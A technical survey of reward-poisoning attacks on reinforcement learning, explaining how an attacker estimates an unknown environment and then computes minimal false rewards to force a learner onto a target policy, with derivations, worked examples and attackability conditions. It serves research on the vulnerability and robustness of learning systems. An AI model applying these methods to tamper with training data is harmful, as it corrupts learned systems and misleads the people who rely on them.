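# Estimation-then-attack poisoning of reinforcement learning when the environment is unknown, and why its guarantees are mainly empirical

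## Reward poisoning and what the attacker knows

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program (the agent, or learner) acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Recommendation systems, conversational assistants and robots can all learn this way. Because the agent learns from the data it receives, anyone who can alter those data during training can influence what it learns. Such tampering is called a poisoning attack, or reward poisoning when the attacker alters the rewards. The attacker usually alters the data to make the agent prefer a particular behaviour.

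Most attacks with mathematical proofs assume that the attacker knows exactly how the environment works, but outsiders rarely do. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dishonest seller on a shopping platform who posts fake purchases and reviews to promote a product, while knowing little about the market or the ranking algorithm. Such an attacker can use estimation-then-attack, which means first watching the system to estimate the environment, then using the estimate to run an attack designed for a known environment.

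### States, actions, rewards and values

A small navigation task from *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduces the vocabulary. The task has five states, which are positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. The agent has two actions, left and right, and moving left from the left-hand end leaves it where it was. Each move has a reward of −0.1, and the goal has a reward of 1.

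The transition probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the row of five, these probabilities are all 0 or 1. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) uses a noisier track of four states, where a move goes as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state.

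A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts: a reward $\tau$ steps away has weight $\gamma^\tau$. States, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard mathematical model of an environment. Two quantities then measure how good a policy is:

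$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau r_\tau \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ \pi\right], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\tau r_\tau \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\right].$$

The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward when the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward when the agent starts in $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

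Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and that the step into the goal gives a reward of 1 instead of −0.1. An agent that always moves right from the left-hand end has an expected return of −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 = 0.458. If it first wastes a move against the wall, its expected return is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.458, or about 0.312. Moving right is therefore better, and a competent learner will discover this if nobody interferes.

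### Interfering with training

Zhang and colleagues' attacker wants the agent to push against the wall whenever it stands at the left-hand end. A test-time attack could try to get this from a trained agent by falsifying what it perceives, for example by changing a few pixels of a video-game frame so that the policy picks the wrong action. The policy doesn't change, so the agent behaves normally again once the deception stops. Poisoning is a training-time attack that changes the policy, so its effect outlasts the interference. A much-cited real case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Twitter users taught to make racist remarks shortly after its release.

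In the row of five, the attacker can succeed by changing a single reward. Pushing left forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.9) = −1, and moving right is worth 0.458, so the attacker must lower the reward for moving right from the left-hand end by more than 1.458. Calculating this amount requires knowing the rewards further along the row and where each move leads, so an attacker who lacks those facts cannot work out how much to subtract.

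An attacker may change the rewards, the states or the actions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) illustrates each with a recommender system. Hiding or faking a user's click poisons the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age falsifies the state, and adding an item to the list of recommendations changes the action.

Tampering with states during training amounts to poisoning the transitions, because the learner forms a wrong idea of where its actions lead. The attacker can alter either the recorded data or the environment itself. In *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024), the attacker sits between the environment and the learner and sometimes replaces the next state in the record with another state that the same action could have reached. In *Spiking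 Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker adjusts physical settings of the training environment, such as friction and gravity, so the actual transitions change. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues prove that changing rewards can always make the attacker's policy optimal if the size of the change is unlimited, but changing transitions may not be able to. For instance, if all rewards are nearly equal, it hardly matters where the agent ends up.

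Action poisoning is weaker still. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021), the attacker swaps the learner's chosen action for another before the environment responds, and the learner treats the result as coming from the action it chose. The attacker can therefore only expose the learner to outcomes that some real action produces. If the attacker's desired policy is the worst one available, the attacker has nothing worse to substitute for the alternatives. The related-work survey in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on poisoning the human preference data used to train language models, divides the field in much the same way. It lists the most citations for reward poisoning, which is the main case from here on.

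### The target policy and the attack cost

The policy that the attacker wants the learner to adopt is the target policy, written $\pi^\dagger$. An attacker could enforce almost any target by rewriting every reward, so the interesting question is how little tampering will do. In Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, the attack cost is the total change to the rewards over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each:

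$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left| r'_{t,h} - r_{t,h}\right|,$$

where $r_{t,h}$ is the true reward at step $h$ of episode $t$ and $r'_{t,h}$ the one that reaches the learner. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues use an average, and add a charge for disobedience. Their attacker faces a series of $L$ learners, each of which takes $T$ steps in the same environment:

$$\mathrm{Cost}(T,L) = \frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\left|r_t^{(l)}-r_t'^{(l)}\right| + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\!\left[a_t^{(l)}\neq\pi^\dagger(s_t^{(l)})\right]\right).$$

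The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 on each step off the target policy and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of each such step. The choice of measure affects what a result means. Liu and Lai count the actions the attacker changes. Zhang and colleagues cap each reward change and count the rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet match the target, but they do not measure the total change in reward.

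Most theorems in this area require an attack's total cost to be $o(T)$, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the cost per episode shrinks towards zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if, for any no-regret learner (the next heading defines the term), some attack of total cost $o(T)$ makes the learner follow $\pi^\dagger$ in all but $o(T)$ episodes. An attack can keep its cost this low only if it leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged. In the row of five, the attack adds about 1.46 to the total cost each time the agent still moves right from the left-hand end, and nothing once the agent has settled on left. If the attack also altered the reward for moving left, the total would keep growing for as long as the learner followed the target policy. In simulations by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues on their four-state track, the total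 cost of attacks that modified the target actions rose in proportion to time.

### Regret, and why it makes a learner steerable

Whether the payments stop depends on the learner, and here the theory relies on regret. Regret is the reward that a learner has forgone by not following the best policy from the start. For a learner that uses policy $\pi^k$ in episode $k$, Liu and Lai write it as

$$\mathrm{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_1^*(s_1^k) - V_1^{\pi^k}(s_1^k)\right],$$

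where $V_1^*$ is the value of the best policy from the first step of an episode and $s_1^k$ is the starting state. A no-regret learner does have regret, but its total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If regret grows like $\sqrt{K}$, a learner has lost 100 units after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average loss per episode has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001. Several well-known algorithms for environments with finitely many states, among them UCRL2, UCBVI and UCB-H, have proofs of this kind.

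This is a promise of good performance, and it tells the attacker a great deal. Suppose the attacker feeds the learner rewards from a fixed false reward function under which $\pi^\dagger$ is best and any episode off the target loses at least 0.1. A learner whose regret after a million episodes is 1,000 can have strayed in at most 10,000 of them, or one per cent. The attacker needs no idea of how the learner works inside. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues prove the general version for learners that maximise average reward per step. If $\pi^\dagger$ beats every other policy by a margin of at least $\epsilon$ in the poisoned environment $M$, the expected share of off-target steps is at most

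$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\epsilon\, T}\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(T,M)] + 2\,\lVert V^{\pi^\dagger}\rVert_\infty\right).$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$, which is at most 1, reflects how often the agent visits the state where it might deviate, and the last term is a constant whose effect fades as $T$ grows. A faster learner has smaller regret and so follows the attacker's target policy sooner; Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues remark that its efficiency will "backfire". The argument requires the false rewards to come from one fixed function, because only then does the learner face an ordinary environment to which its regret bound applies. If the attacker has to revise the rewards midway as its estimates improve, that step needs a separate justification.

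### Two kinds of ignorance

An attacker may not know the environment (its rewards and transition probabilities) or the learner (its algorithm and internal state). The word "black-box" is used for both, and its meaning varies between papers. Li and colleagues use it for an unknown environment, and mention separately that the attacker need not know the learning algorithm. Liu and Lai use it when both are unknown. Sun and colleagues assume an unknown environment throughout and call an attacker "white-box" if it can see the learner's algorithm and policy, so Li and colleagues would call the same attacker black-box. Xu and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling their setting "double-black-box". The table gives one published attack for each combination of known or unknown environment and learner.

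| | Learner known | Learner unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Environment known | Zhang and colleagues: rewards poisoned in response to the current Q-table of a Q-learning agent | Rakhsha and colleagues (2020): rewards or transitions poisoned against any no-regret learner |
| Environment unknown | Sun and colleagues: the "white-box" variant of VA2C-P, which copies the learner's policy to predict its next update | Rakhsha and colleagues (2021): U2, which explores first and then poisons rewards |

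Estimation-then-attack belongs in the bottom row. Knowing the learner is useful, but the attacker can often do without it because a regret bound can replace that knowledge. Knowledge of the environment has no comparable substitute, and the attacker needs it to determine how large the false rewards have to be.

Attacks on an "unknown" environment also differ in what the attacker knows at the start. U2 starts without the rewards and transition probabilities, but its inputs include the sets of states and actions, the discount factor, the distribution of starting states and the noise level of the rewards. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely each one is. In the work of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker has to estimate the environment but can assume that the learner is an optimistic model-based algorithm similar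 to UCRL.

### The two-stage pipeline

In the first stage the attacker collects records of states, actions, rewards and next states, either by watching learners without interfering or by giving them rewards that encourage them to explore. From these records it estimates each action's average reward and how often the action leads to each next state. In the second stage it gives the estimate to an attack designed for a known environment, which computes false rewards that should make $\pi^\dagger$ optimal. A plug-in attack treats the best estimate as the true environment. A more careful attacker builds a confidence set, a range of environments that contains the true one with a stated probability, and picks rewards that would work in all of them. Learners then train on the false rewards, and the attack succeeds if the estimate was accurate enough at every relevant state and action.

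### Three kinds of guarantee

The evidence that such a pipeline works varies in strength. U2 has a full proof. Under assumptions about the environment and the learners, its main theorem bounds the cost of the whole attack with high probability, and supporting lemmas show that the exploration stage gathers enough data. These assumptions can be demanding. The theorem requires every policy to visit every state with positive probability. The row of five would fail this requirement if each episode began at the left-hand end, because an agent that always pushes left would never reach the other positions.

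A conditional guarantee is a theorem that assumes some of the hard steps have already been done. The black-box theorem of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, for example, bounds the attack cost under several assumptions, including that the first stage has succeeded. Even if the proof is correct, anyone applying the theorem still has to check whether its assumptions hold in their case.

Empirical guarantees are based on experiments. Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on several deep reinforcement learning agents and environments, Xu and colleagues tested their attack on a grid-world navigation task and a continuous control task, and Li and colleagues tested theirs in a maze. These results show that an attack can work against fairly complex systems, often well beyond those that current proofs cover, but they provide no bound for untested environments or learners.

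Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, who focus on linear MDPs (environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in some set of features), call estimation-then-attack the "standard" paradigm. They add that the guarantees for their own black-box attack are "primarily empirical", like those of earlier estimation-based attacks. This is a fair description of the field but a little too broad. U2 is an estimation-based attack with a full proof, Liu and Lai prove a cost bound for an action-poisoning attack that estimates the target policy's Q-values as it runs, and the 2026 paper itself contains the conditional theorem just mentioned.

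## The attack on a known environment

The second stage of U2 adapts a 2020 attack that Rakhsha and colleagues designed for an attacker who knows every reward and transition probability. The attack keeps the true rewards for the target actions and subtracts a fixed amount from the others, so that $\pi^\dagger$ becomes the best policy by a chosen margin $\epsilon$. The difficulty is working out how much to subtract.

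### The size of the deduction

For $\pi^\dagger$ to be best, it has to beat every other policy, and there are usually too many to check. With two actions and 100 states, there are more than $10^{30}$ policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only has to check the neighbours of $\pi^\dagger$, the policies that differ from it in a single state. The neighbour $\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi^\dagger$ everywhere else, so there are 100 neighbours in this example. If $\pi^\dagger$ beats each neighbour by at least $\epsilon$, it beats every other policy by at least $\epsilon$.

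Let $\Delta(s,a)$ be the amount that the attacker subtracts from the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The smallest amount that works, in the notation that Rakhsha and colleagues use in the U2 paper, is

$$\Delta^*(s,a) = \left[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) + \frac{\epsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\,\right]^+ \quad\text{for } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s),$$

and zero for the target action.

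The difference $Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$ is what the agent gains by taking $a$ once and then returning to the target policy. Subtracting this gain makes $a$ and the target action equally good. Both values are for the target policy in the true environment, so the attacker doesn't need to find the best policy.

The fraction adds the margin. Its denominator, $\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)$, is the share of time the agent spends in $s$ if it always takes $a$ there. A deduction in $s$ lowers the neighbour policy's reward only while the agent is in $s$, so if the agent spends a tenth of its time there, the attacker must subtract $10\epsilon$ per visit to lower the policy's average reward by $\epsilon$.

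$[x]^+$ means the larger of $x$ and 0. If an action is already worse than the target action by more than the margin, the attacker does not change its reward.

The 2020 paper has a different-looking formula, $[(\rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} - \rho^{\pi^\dagger} + \epsilon)/\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)]^+$, where $\rho^\pi$ is the score of policy $\pi$, in that paper its long-run average reward per step. The two agree because of an identity that links scores to action values:

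$$\rho^{\pi^\dagger} - \rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}} = \mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)\left(V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) - Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)\right).$$

The attacker can calculate each deduction separately. An agent that follows $\pi^\dagger$ never receives the lowered rewards, so $V^{\pi^\dagger}$ stays the same, and lowering one non-target reward doesn't change how much another must be lowered. Any set of deductions that works must therefore be at least as large as $\Delta^*$ at every state and action. Rakhsha and colleagues did the calculation for a 100-state chain in about 0.6 seconds.

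### A two-state example

Take an environment with two states, X and Y, and a discount factor of 0.9. In X the agent can "stay", which pays 0.5 and leads to Y with probability 0.1, or "go", which pays 0.6 and leads to Y with probability 0.5. If it does not reach Y, it remains in X. Y offers no choice: it pays 1 and returns the agent to X. The attacker wants the agent to stay. The values of the target policy satisfy

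$$V(X) = 0.5 + 0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(X) + 0.1\,V(Y)\,], \qquad V(Y) = 1 + 0.9\,V(X),$$

which gives $V(X) \approx 5.413$ and $V(Y) \approx 5.872$. Going once and then returning to the target policy is worth

$$Q(X,\text{go}) = 0.6 + 0.9\,[\,0.5 \times 5.413 + 0.5 \times 5.872\,] \approx 5.678.$$

The gain from going is about 0.265, so the attacker must subtract more than that from the reward for "go".

This is much less than the harm to the learner. In the true environment, an agent that always goes has an expected return of 7.241 from X, so switching to the target policy lowers its return by about 1.83. A deduction of 0.265 can outweigh this loss because it applies every time the agent goes. Once the reward for "go" falls to 0.335, always going has an expected return of 5.413, the same as always staying.

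To add a margin, the attacker needs $\mu$. If the agent starts in X and always chooses "go", it spends about 69 per cent of its time in X, with later steps discounted. A margin of $\epsilon = 0.1$ then adds $0.1/0.69 \approx 0.145$, for a total deduction of about 0.410. The reward for "go" now appears to be 0.190. These figures depend on the transition probabilities, so an attacker who has misjudged how often "go" leads to Y will subtract the wrong amount.

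### The scale of the margin

The three papers by Rakhsha and coauthors don't all measure a policy's score the same way, and the difference can change the margin term by a factor of $1-\gamma$.

In the 2020 paper the learner maximises average reward, without discounting, and $\mu$ is the ordinary long-run share of time in a state. No factor of $1-\gamma$ arises. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, the journal version of that paper, extended the attack to discounted rewards. They define

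$$\mu^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t = s), \qquad \rho^\pi = \sum_s \mu^\pi(s)\,R(s,\pi(s)).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1 and the score equal to $1-\gamma$ times the usual discounted return. Since the shares and the score are scaled by the same factor, the margin term is still exactly $\epsilon/\mu$.

The U2 paper scales $\mu$ by $1-\gamma$ but defines the score as the plain discounted return. Under those definitions, the right-hand side of the identity above must be multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the exact margin term becomes $(1-\gamma)\epsilon/\mu$. But the proofs in the appendix use the identity for the scaled score, so the published formula is correct if $\epsilon$ is a margin in the scaled score.

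In the two-state example, a margin of 0.1 in the scaled score requires an extra deduction of 0.145, whereas a margin of 0.1 in plain discounted return requires only 0.0145. An attacker who confuses the two and subtracts too much still succeeds, but lowers the reward by about 0.13 more than necessary each time the agent goes. An attacker who subtracts too little leaves $\pi^\dagger$ best by only a tenth of the intended margin, so a guarantee about how often the learner makes mistakes of size $\epsilon$ no longer covers every departure from the target.

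### Why the total cost grows slowly

The attack cost is zero when the agent takes a target action and $\Delta^*(s,a)$ when it takes another. The regret bound given earlier limits the number of off-target steps, which is enough to bound the total cost.

For a learner that maximises average reward, the proof of that bound takes a few lines. Let $R'$ be the false reward function and $\rho$ the average reward of $\pi^\dagger$, which is now the best achievable. In this setting $V$ and $Q$ measure expected reward above or below that average, and they satisfy $Q(s,a) = R'(s,a) - \rho + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, where $s'$ is the next state. Rearranging gives the reward that the learner forgoes at step $t$:

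$$\rho - R'(s_t,a_t) = \big[V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big] + \big[\mathbb{E}\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big].$$

Summed over all steps, the left-hand side is the learner's expected regret. All but the first and last values in the second bracket cancel, so its total stays bounded however long training lasts. The first bracket is zero when the agent takes the target action, and the attacker chose the deductions so that it is at least $\epsilon/\mu_{\max}$ otherwise. Each off-target step therefore adds at least this much to the regret. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the number of off-target steps must too.

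The total cost is at most that number times the largest deduction. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the cost does too, and the average cost per step shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

For learners that discount future rewards, Rakhsha and colleagues replace regret with a count of suboptimal steps. A step is suboptimal if no policy within $\epsilon$ of the best would take that action. Under the false rewards, $\pi^\dagger$ is the only such policy, so every departure from it counts. Suppose the learner in the two-state example takes 10,000 suboptimal steps out of a million. Each adds 0.410 to the attack cost, for a total of 4,100, or 0.0041 per step. If the count grows with the square root of time, then after ten million steps the total attack cost is about 13,000 and the average falls to 0.0013 per step.

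This argument doesn't apply to a learner that never stops exploring. The journal paper's simulations include a Q-learning agent with a constant exploration setting of 0.001. Its share of off-target steps and the attacker's average cost fell at first and then levelled off, while both kept falling for UCRL, a no-regret algorithm. The total cost of attacking such a Q-learning agent eventually grows in proportion to time, though at a low rate.

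A larger margin reduces the number of off-target steps but requires a larger reward change at each one. It may also push the false rewards outside the expected range. If rewards in the two-state example must stay above zero, the attacker can subtract at most 0.6 from "go", which limits $\epsilon$ to about 0.23.

### Poisoning a stored data set

Leaving the target rewards alone makes sense when the attacker's changes count at every step. If the learner instead plans from a fixed description of the environment, the changes count only once, and the attacker can do better by changing all the rewards a little. In the two-state example, the attacker can raise the reward for "stay" by 0.10 and lower the rewards for "go" and for Y by the same amount. Lowering Y's reward helps because "go" leads there more often. These changes make the two policies equally good, and the largest single change is 0.10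 instead of 0.265.

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studies a one-off attack on a stored file of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker edits the file before the learner fits a model of the environment to it and computes the best policy for that model. Rakhsha and colleagues note that their own attacks also work on this learner if the attacker edits the recorded rewards to poison the rewards, or the recorded next states to poison the transitions. If the attacker edits only rewards, finding the smallest edit that works is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve efficiently.

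Suppose the learner estimates each reward by averaging the matching records. To lower the estimate for "go" by 0.265, the attacker can subtract 0.265 from the reward in each record of that action. With 1,000 such records, the changes total 265.

This attacker needs to know the model that the learner will fit, not the real environment. An attacker who can read the file and knows the fitting method can compute that model exactly. The attack still works if the records misrepresent the real environment, because the attacker and the learner share the same error. An attacker who poisons rewards during live training can't rely on this, because the learner will go on to collect data from the real environment.

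### Limits on each change

The attacks so far can make any single change as large as necessary. Zhang and colleagues instead cap every change at an amount $\Delta$, and ask how large the cap must be for an attack on Q-learning to succeed. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of estimates of $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The answer depends on the gaps in $Q^*$ between actions. When $\pi^\dagger$ specifies one action per state, the thresholds are

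$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big],$$

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[\max_{a\neq\pi^\dagger(s)}Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big]^+,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy in the true environment. If the cap is below $\Delta_1$, the learner eventually settles on $\pi^*$ despite the attack. Below $\Delta_2$ the attacker cannot enforce the whole target policy, although it may keep the learner from settling on $\pi^*$. Above $\Delta_3$ an attack exists that enforces the target in all but a finite number of rounds.

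The first two thresholds follow from how far the attacker can move the table. Changing the reward by $\Delta$ at every step moves any entry by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$ after discounting, so two entries keep their order if the gap between them is larger than $2\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. For $\Delta_3$, Zhang and colleagues construct a table in which the target action is best, then work out which rewards would produce it. Moving each entry by half the gap requires changing the reward by up to $1+\gamma$ times that amount.

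In the two-state example, $Q^*(X,\text{go}) \approx 7.241$ and $Q^*(X,\text{stay}) \approx 7.042$, a gap of 0.199. Both $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are about 0.010, and $\Delta_3$ is about 0.189. The theorems do not establish whether an attack is possible when the cap is between these two values. In this example, an attack is possible in part of that range, since the one that changes all three rewards needs a cap only slightly above 0.10.

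An attack that succeeds in this sense may still be slow and require continued changes to the rewards. Zhang and colleagues' construction for $\Delta_3$ may alter the rewards for target actions, so the attacker may have to keep changing rewards even after the learner has adopted the target policy. Their bound on the number of off-target rounds for this fixed attack can grow exponentially with the number of states, because an agent that explores at random may take that long to try everything. They also design an attack that adjusts the rewards as the learner's table changes. In environments such as grid worlds, the number of rounds this attack needs is only polynomial in the number of states, provided that the cap is large enough and the attacker cares about only a few states.

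### The attackability test

With finitely many states and no cap, an attacker can always lower one reward without affecting the rest, but it may not be able to in a linear MDP. There, each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ with $d$ entries, and its reward at step $h$ of an episode is $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$, the sum of the features weighted by a parameter vector $\theta_h$. A false linear reward function uses different weights, $\theta_h^\dagger$, and changing one weight alters the reward of every state-action pair for which the corresponding feature is nonzero.

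Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn the attacker's problem into an optimisation over these weights:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\{\theta_h^\dagger\}}\ \epsilon \quad \text{subject to}\quad
& Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \quad \text{for all } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s),\\
& \langle\theta_h^\dagger-\theta_h,\ \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\rangle = 0,\\
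& \lVert\theta_h^\dagger\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The top constraint requires the target action to beat every alternative by at least $\epsilon$ under the false rewards. It applies only to states that the target policy can reach at step $h$, so the test, unlike U2's theorem, does not require every policy to visit every state. The equality covers the same states and keeps the target rewards unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows the target policy. The last line limits the length of the false weight vector to what the definition of a linear MDP allows for the true one. Without this limit, the attacker could scale up any successful change and make the margin arbitrarily large.

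By their Theorem 4.2, the environment is attackable exactly when $\epsilon^* > 0$, and the solution then defines the attack. The attacker gives the agent the false reward $\langle\phi(s,a),\theta_h^\dagger\rangle$ whenever it takes a non-target action or enters a state that the target policy would never reach. The total cost is sublinear by the regret argument.

If $\epsilon^* < 0$, then whatever weights the attacker chooses, some other action looks strictly better than the target action in at least one state that matters. If $\epsilon^* = 0$, the attacker can at best create a tie, and a no-regret learner has no reason to choose the target action over one that looks equally good. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call the environment intrinsically robust in both cases.

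An environment counts as attackable here only if an attack that needs little corruption exists against every no-regret learner, so one resistant learner is enough to make it robust. For negative $\epsilon^*$, the resistant learner in the proof is LSVI-UCB, a standard linear-MDP algorithm with no special defences. Other learners might still be vulnerable in the same environment. When $\epsilon^*$ is exactly zero, the proof sketch rules out only attacks that use false rewards of the form in the program.

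### How shared features block an attack

A single-step task shows how features can protect a learner. The agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability, takes one action and receives a reward. The target action has reward 0.2 and feature vector $(1,0)$ in A, and reward 0.8 and feature vector $(0,1)$ in B. State A has one alternative action, with reward 0.5 and feature vector $(0.5, 0.5)$, and state B has no alternative.

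The attacker wants to push the alternative's reward below 0.2, but that reward is always the average of the two target rewards, which the equality constraint fixes at 0.2 and 0.8. No choice of weights can move it from 0.5, so $\epsilon^* = -0.3$ and the task is robust. An attacker could still falsify the alternative's reward each time the agent chose it, but a learner that knows the features would also use the rewards it has observed for the target actions, which imply that the alternative's reward is 0.5.

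Now suppose there is a third feature, with a true weight of 0.5, that neither target action has, and that the alternative's features are $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. The alternative's true reward is still 0.5, but the attacker can now reduce it by lowering the third weight, which doesn't affect the target actions' rewards. At the lowest third weight within the limit, about −1.52, the alternative's reward falls to 0.095. The margin is then about +0.105, so the task is attackable even though every true reward is the same as before.

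In a one-step task, the attacker can therefore use only the part of an alternative's features that no combination of the target actions' features can reproduce. With more steps, it can also use the rewards that follow the alternative, but the same restriction applies to those. When each state and action has its own feature, no features are shared, and only the limit on the weights constrains the attacker. That limit can matter too, as in a two-step counterexample with finitely many states from earlier work by Rangi and colleagues, for which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues calculate $\epsilon^* = -0.1$.

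The test's result depends on the features, so two descriptions of the same environment can give opposite results. This matters in experiments where the features are learned. The test also applies only to the given target. If the attacker would accept any of several actions in a state, the program can choose among them, provided that all the resulting policies reach the same states.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also connect their test to the thresholds of Zhang and colleagues. They replace the limit on the weights with a cap $\Delta$ on each reward change and give the resulting margin as $\frac{2}{1+\gamma}(\Delta - \Delta_3)$. This formula applies when the attack may alter target rewards, but not under the equality constraint, which keeps them fixed. With a cap of 0.25 in the two-state example, the formula gives a margin of about +0.06, so the target is enforceable if target rewards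 may change. If they must stay fixed, the reward for "go" has to fall by 0.265, which exceeds the cap.

The attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. The table lists the quantities that an attacker in an unknown environment would have to estimate.

| Attack | Quantities needed from the environment | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues (2020), average reward | Average reward of $\pi^\dagger$ and of each neighbour; share of time each neighbour spends in the state where it differs | A no-regret learner |
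| Rakhsha and colleagues (2021), discounted reward | $Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a)$ and $V^{\pi^\dagger}(s)$; discounted share of time for each neighbour, which also depends on the starting states | A learner that takes few suboptimal steps |
| Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, attackability test | Features $\phi$; reward weights $\theta_h$; transition probabilities; the states that $\pi^\dagger$ reaches at each step | A no-regret learner |
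| Zhang and colleagues, fixed attack | $Q^*(s,a)$; average rewards; transition probabilities | A Q-learning agent; a cap above $\Delta_3$ |
| Zhang and colleagues, adaptive attack | Transition probabilities, to steer the agent towards the target states | The learner's current Q-table and learning rate; a larger cap |
| Ma and colleagues (2019), stored data | None beyond the records in the file | Permission to edit the file; the learner's fitting method |

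## How estimation error weakens the attack

The deduction formula gives the smallest change that works, but an attacker in an unknown environment has to apply it to estimates. If estimation error makes the deduction slightly too small, the attack can fail completely, whereas a deduction that is slightly too large only makes the change a little bigger than necessary.

### A deduction that falls short

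In the two-state example, "go" leads from X to Y with probability 0.5, and the attacker has to subtract more than 0.265 from the reward for "go". Suppose the attacker knows everything about the environment except this probability. It has seen learners take "go" 30 times and arrive in Y nine times, so it estimates the probability as 0.3. When the true probability is 0.5, nine or fewer arrivals in 30 attempts happen about 2 per cent of the time.

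Write $q$ for the probability that "go" reaches Y. The gain from going once and then returning to the target policy is

$$0.1 + 0.9\,(q - 0.1)\,[V(Y) - V(X)], \qquad V(Y)-V(X) \approx 0.459.$$

The 0.1 is the extra immediate reward for going, and the rest is the benefit of reaching Y more often than by staying. The gain is 0.265 when $q = 0.5$, but only 0.183 with the estimate of 0.3. The attacker adds a safety margin of 0.05 to the 0.183 and therefore subtracts 0.233.

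The learner now receives 0.367 for going. Always going has an expected return of 5.637 from X, and always staying has 5.413, so "go" is still the best action. A no-regret learner will discover this, and the regret bound that should have limited the total change to the rewards now limits how often the learner stays. The learner spends about two-thirds of its steps in X and goes almost every time, and the attacker changes the reward by 0.233 each time it does. The total change is about 155,000 over a million steps and keeps growing in proportion to time. In the earlier calculation, the successful attack had 10,000 off-target steps and a total change of 4,100.

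An error in the other direction does much less damage. If the attacker estimates $q$ as 0.7, it subtracts 0.398, which is 0.083 more than with the correct estimate. The target policy still becomes the best one, so the attacker subtracts this excess only on off-target steps. Over 10,000 such steps, the error adds about 830 to the total amount subtracted.

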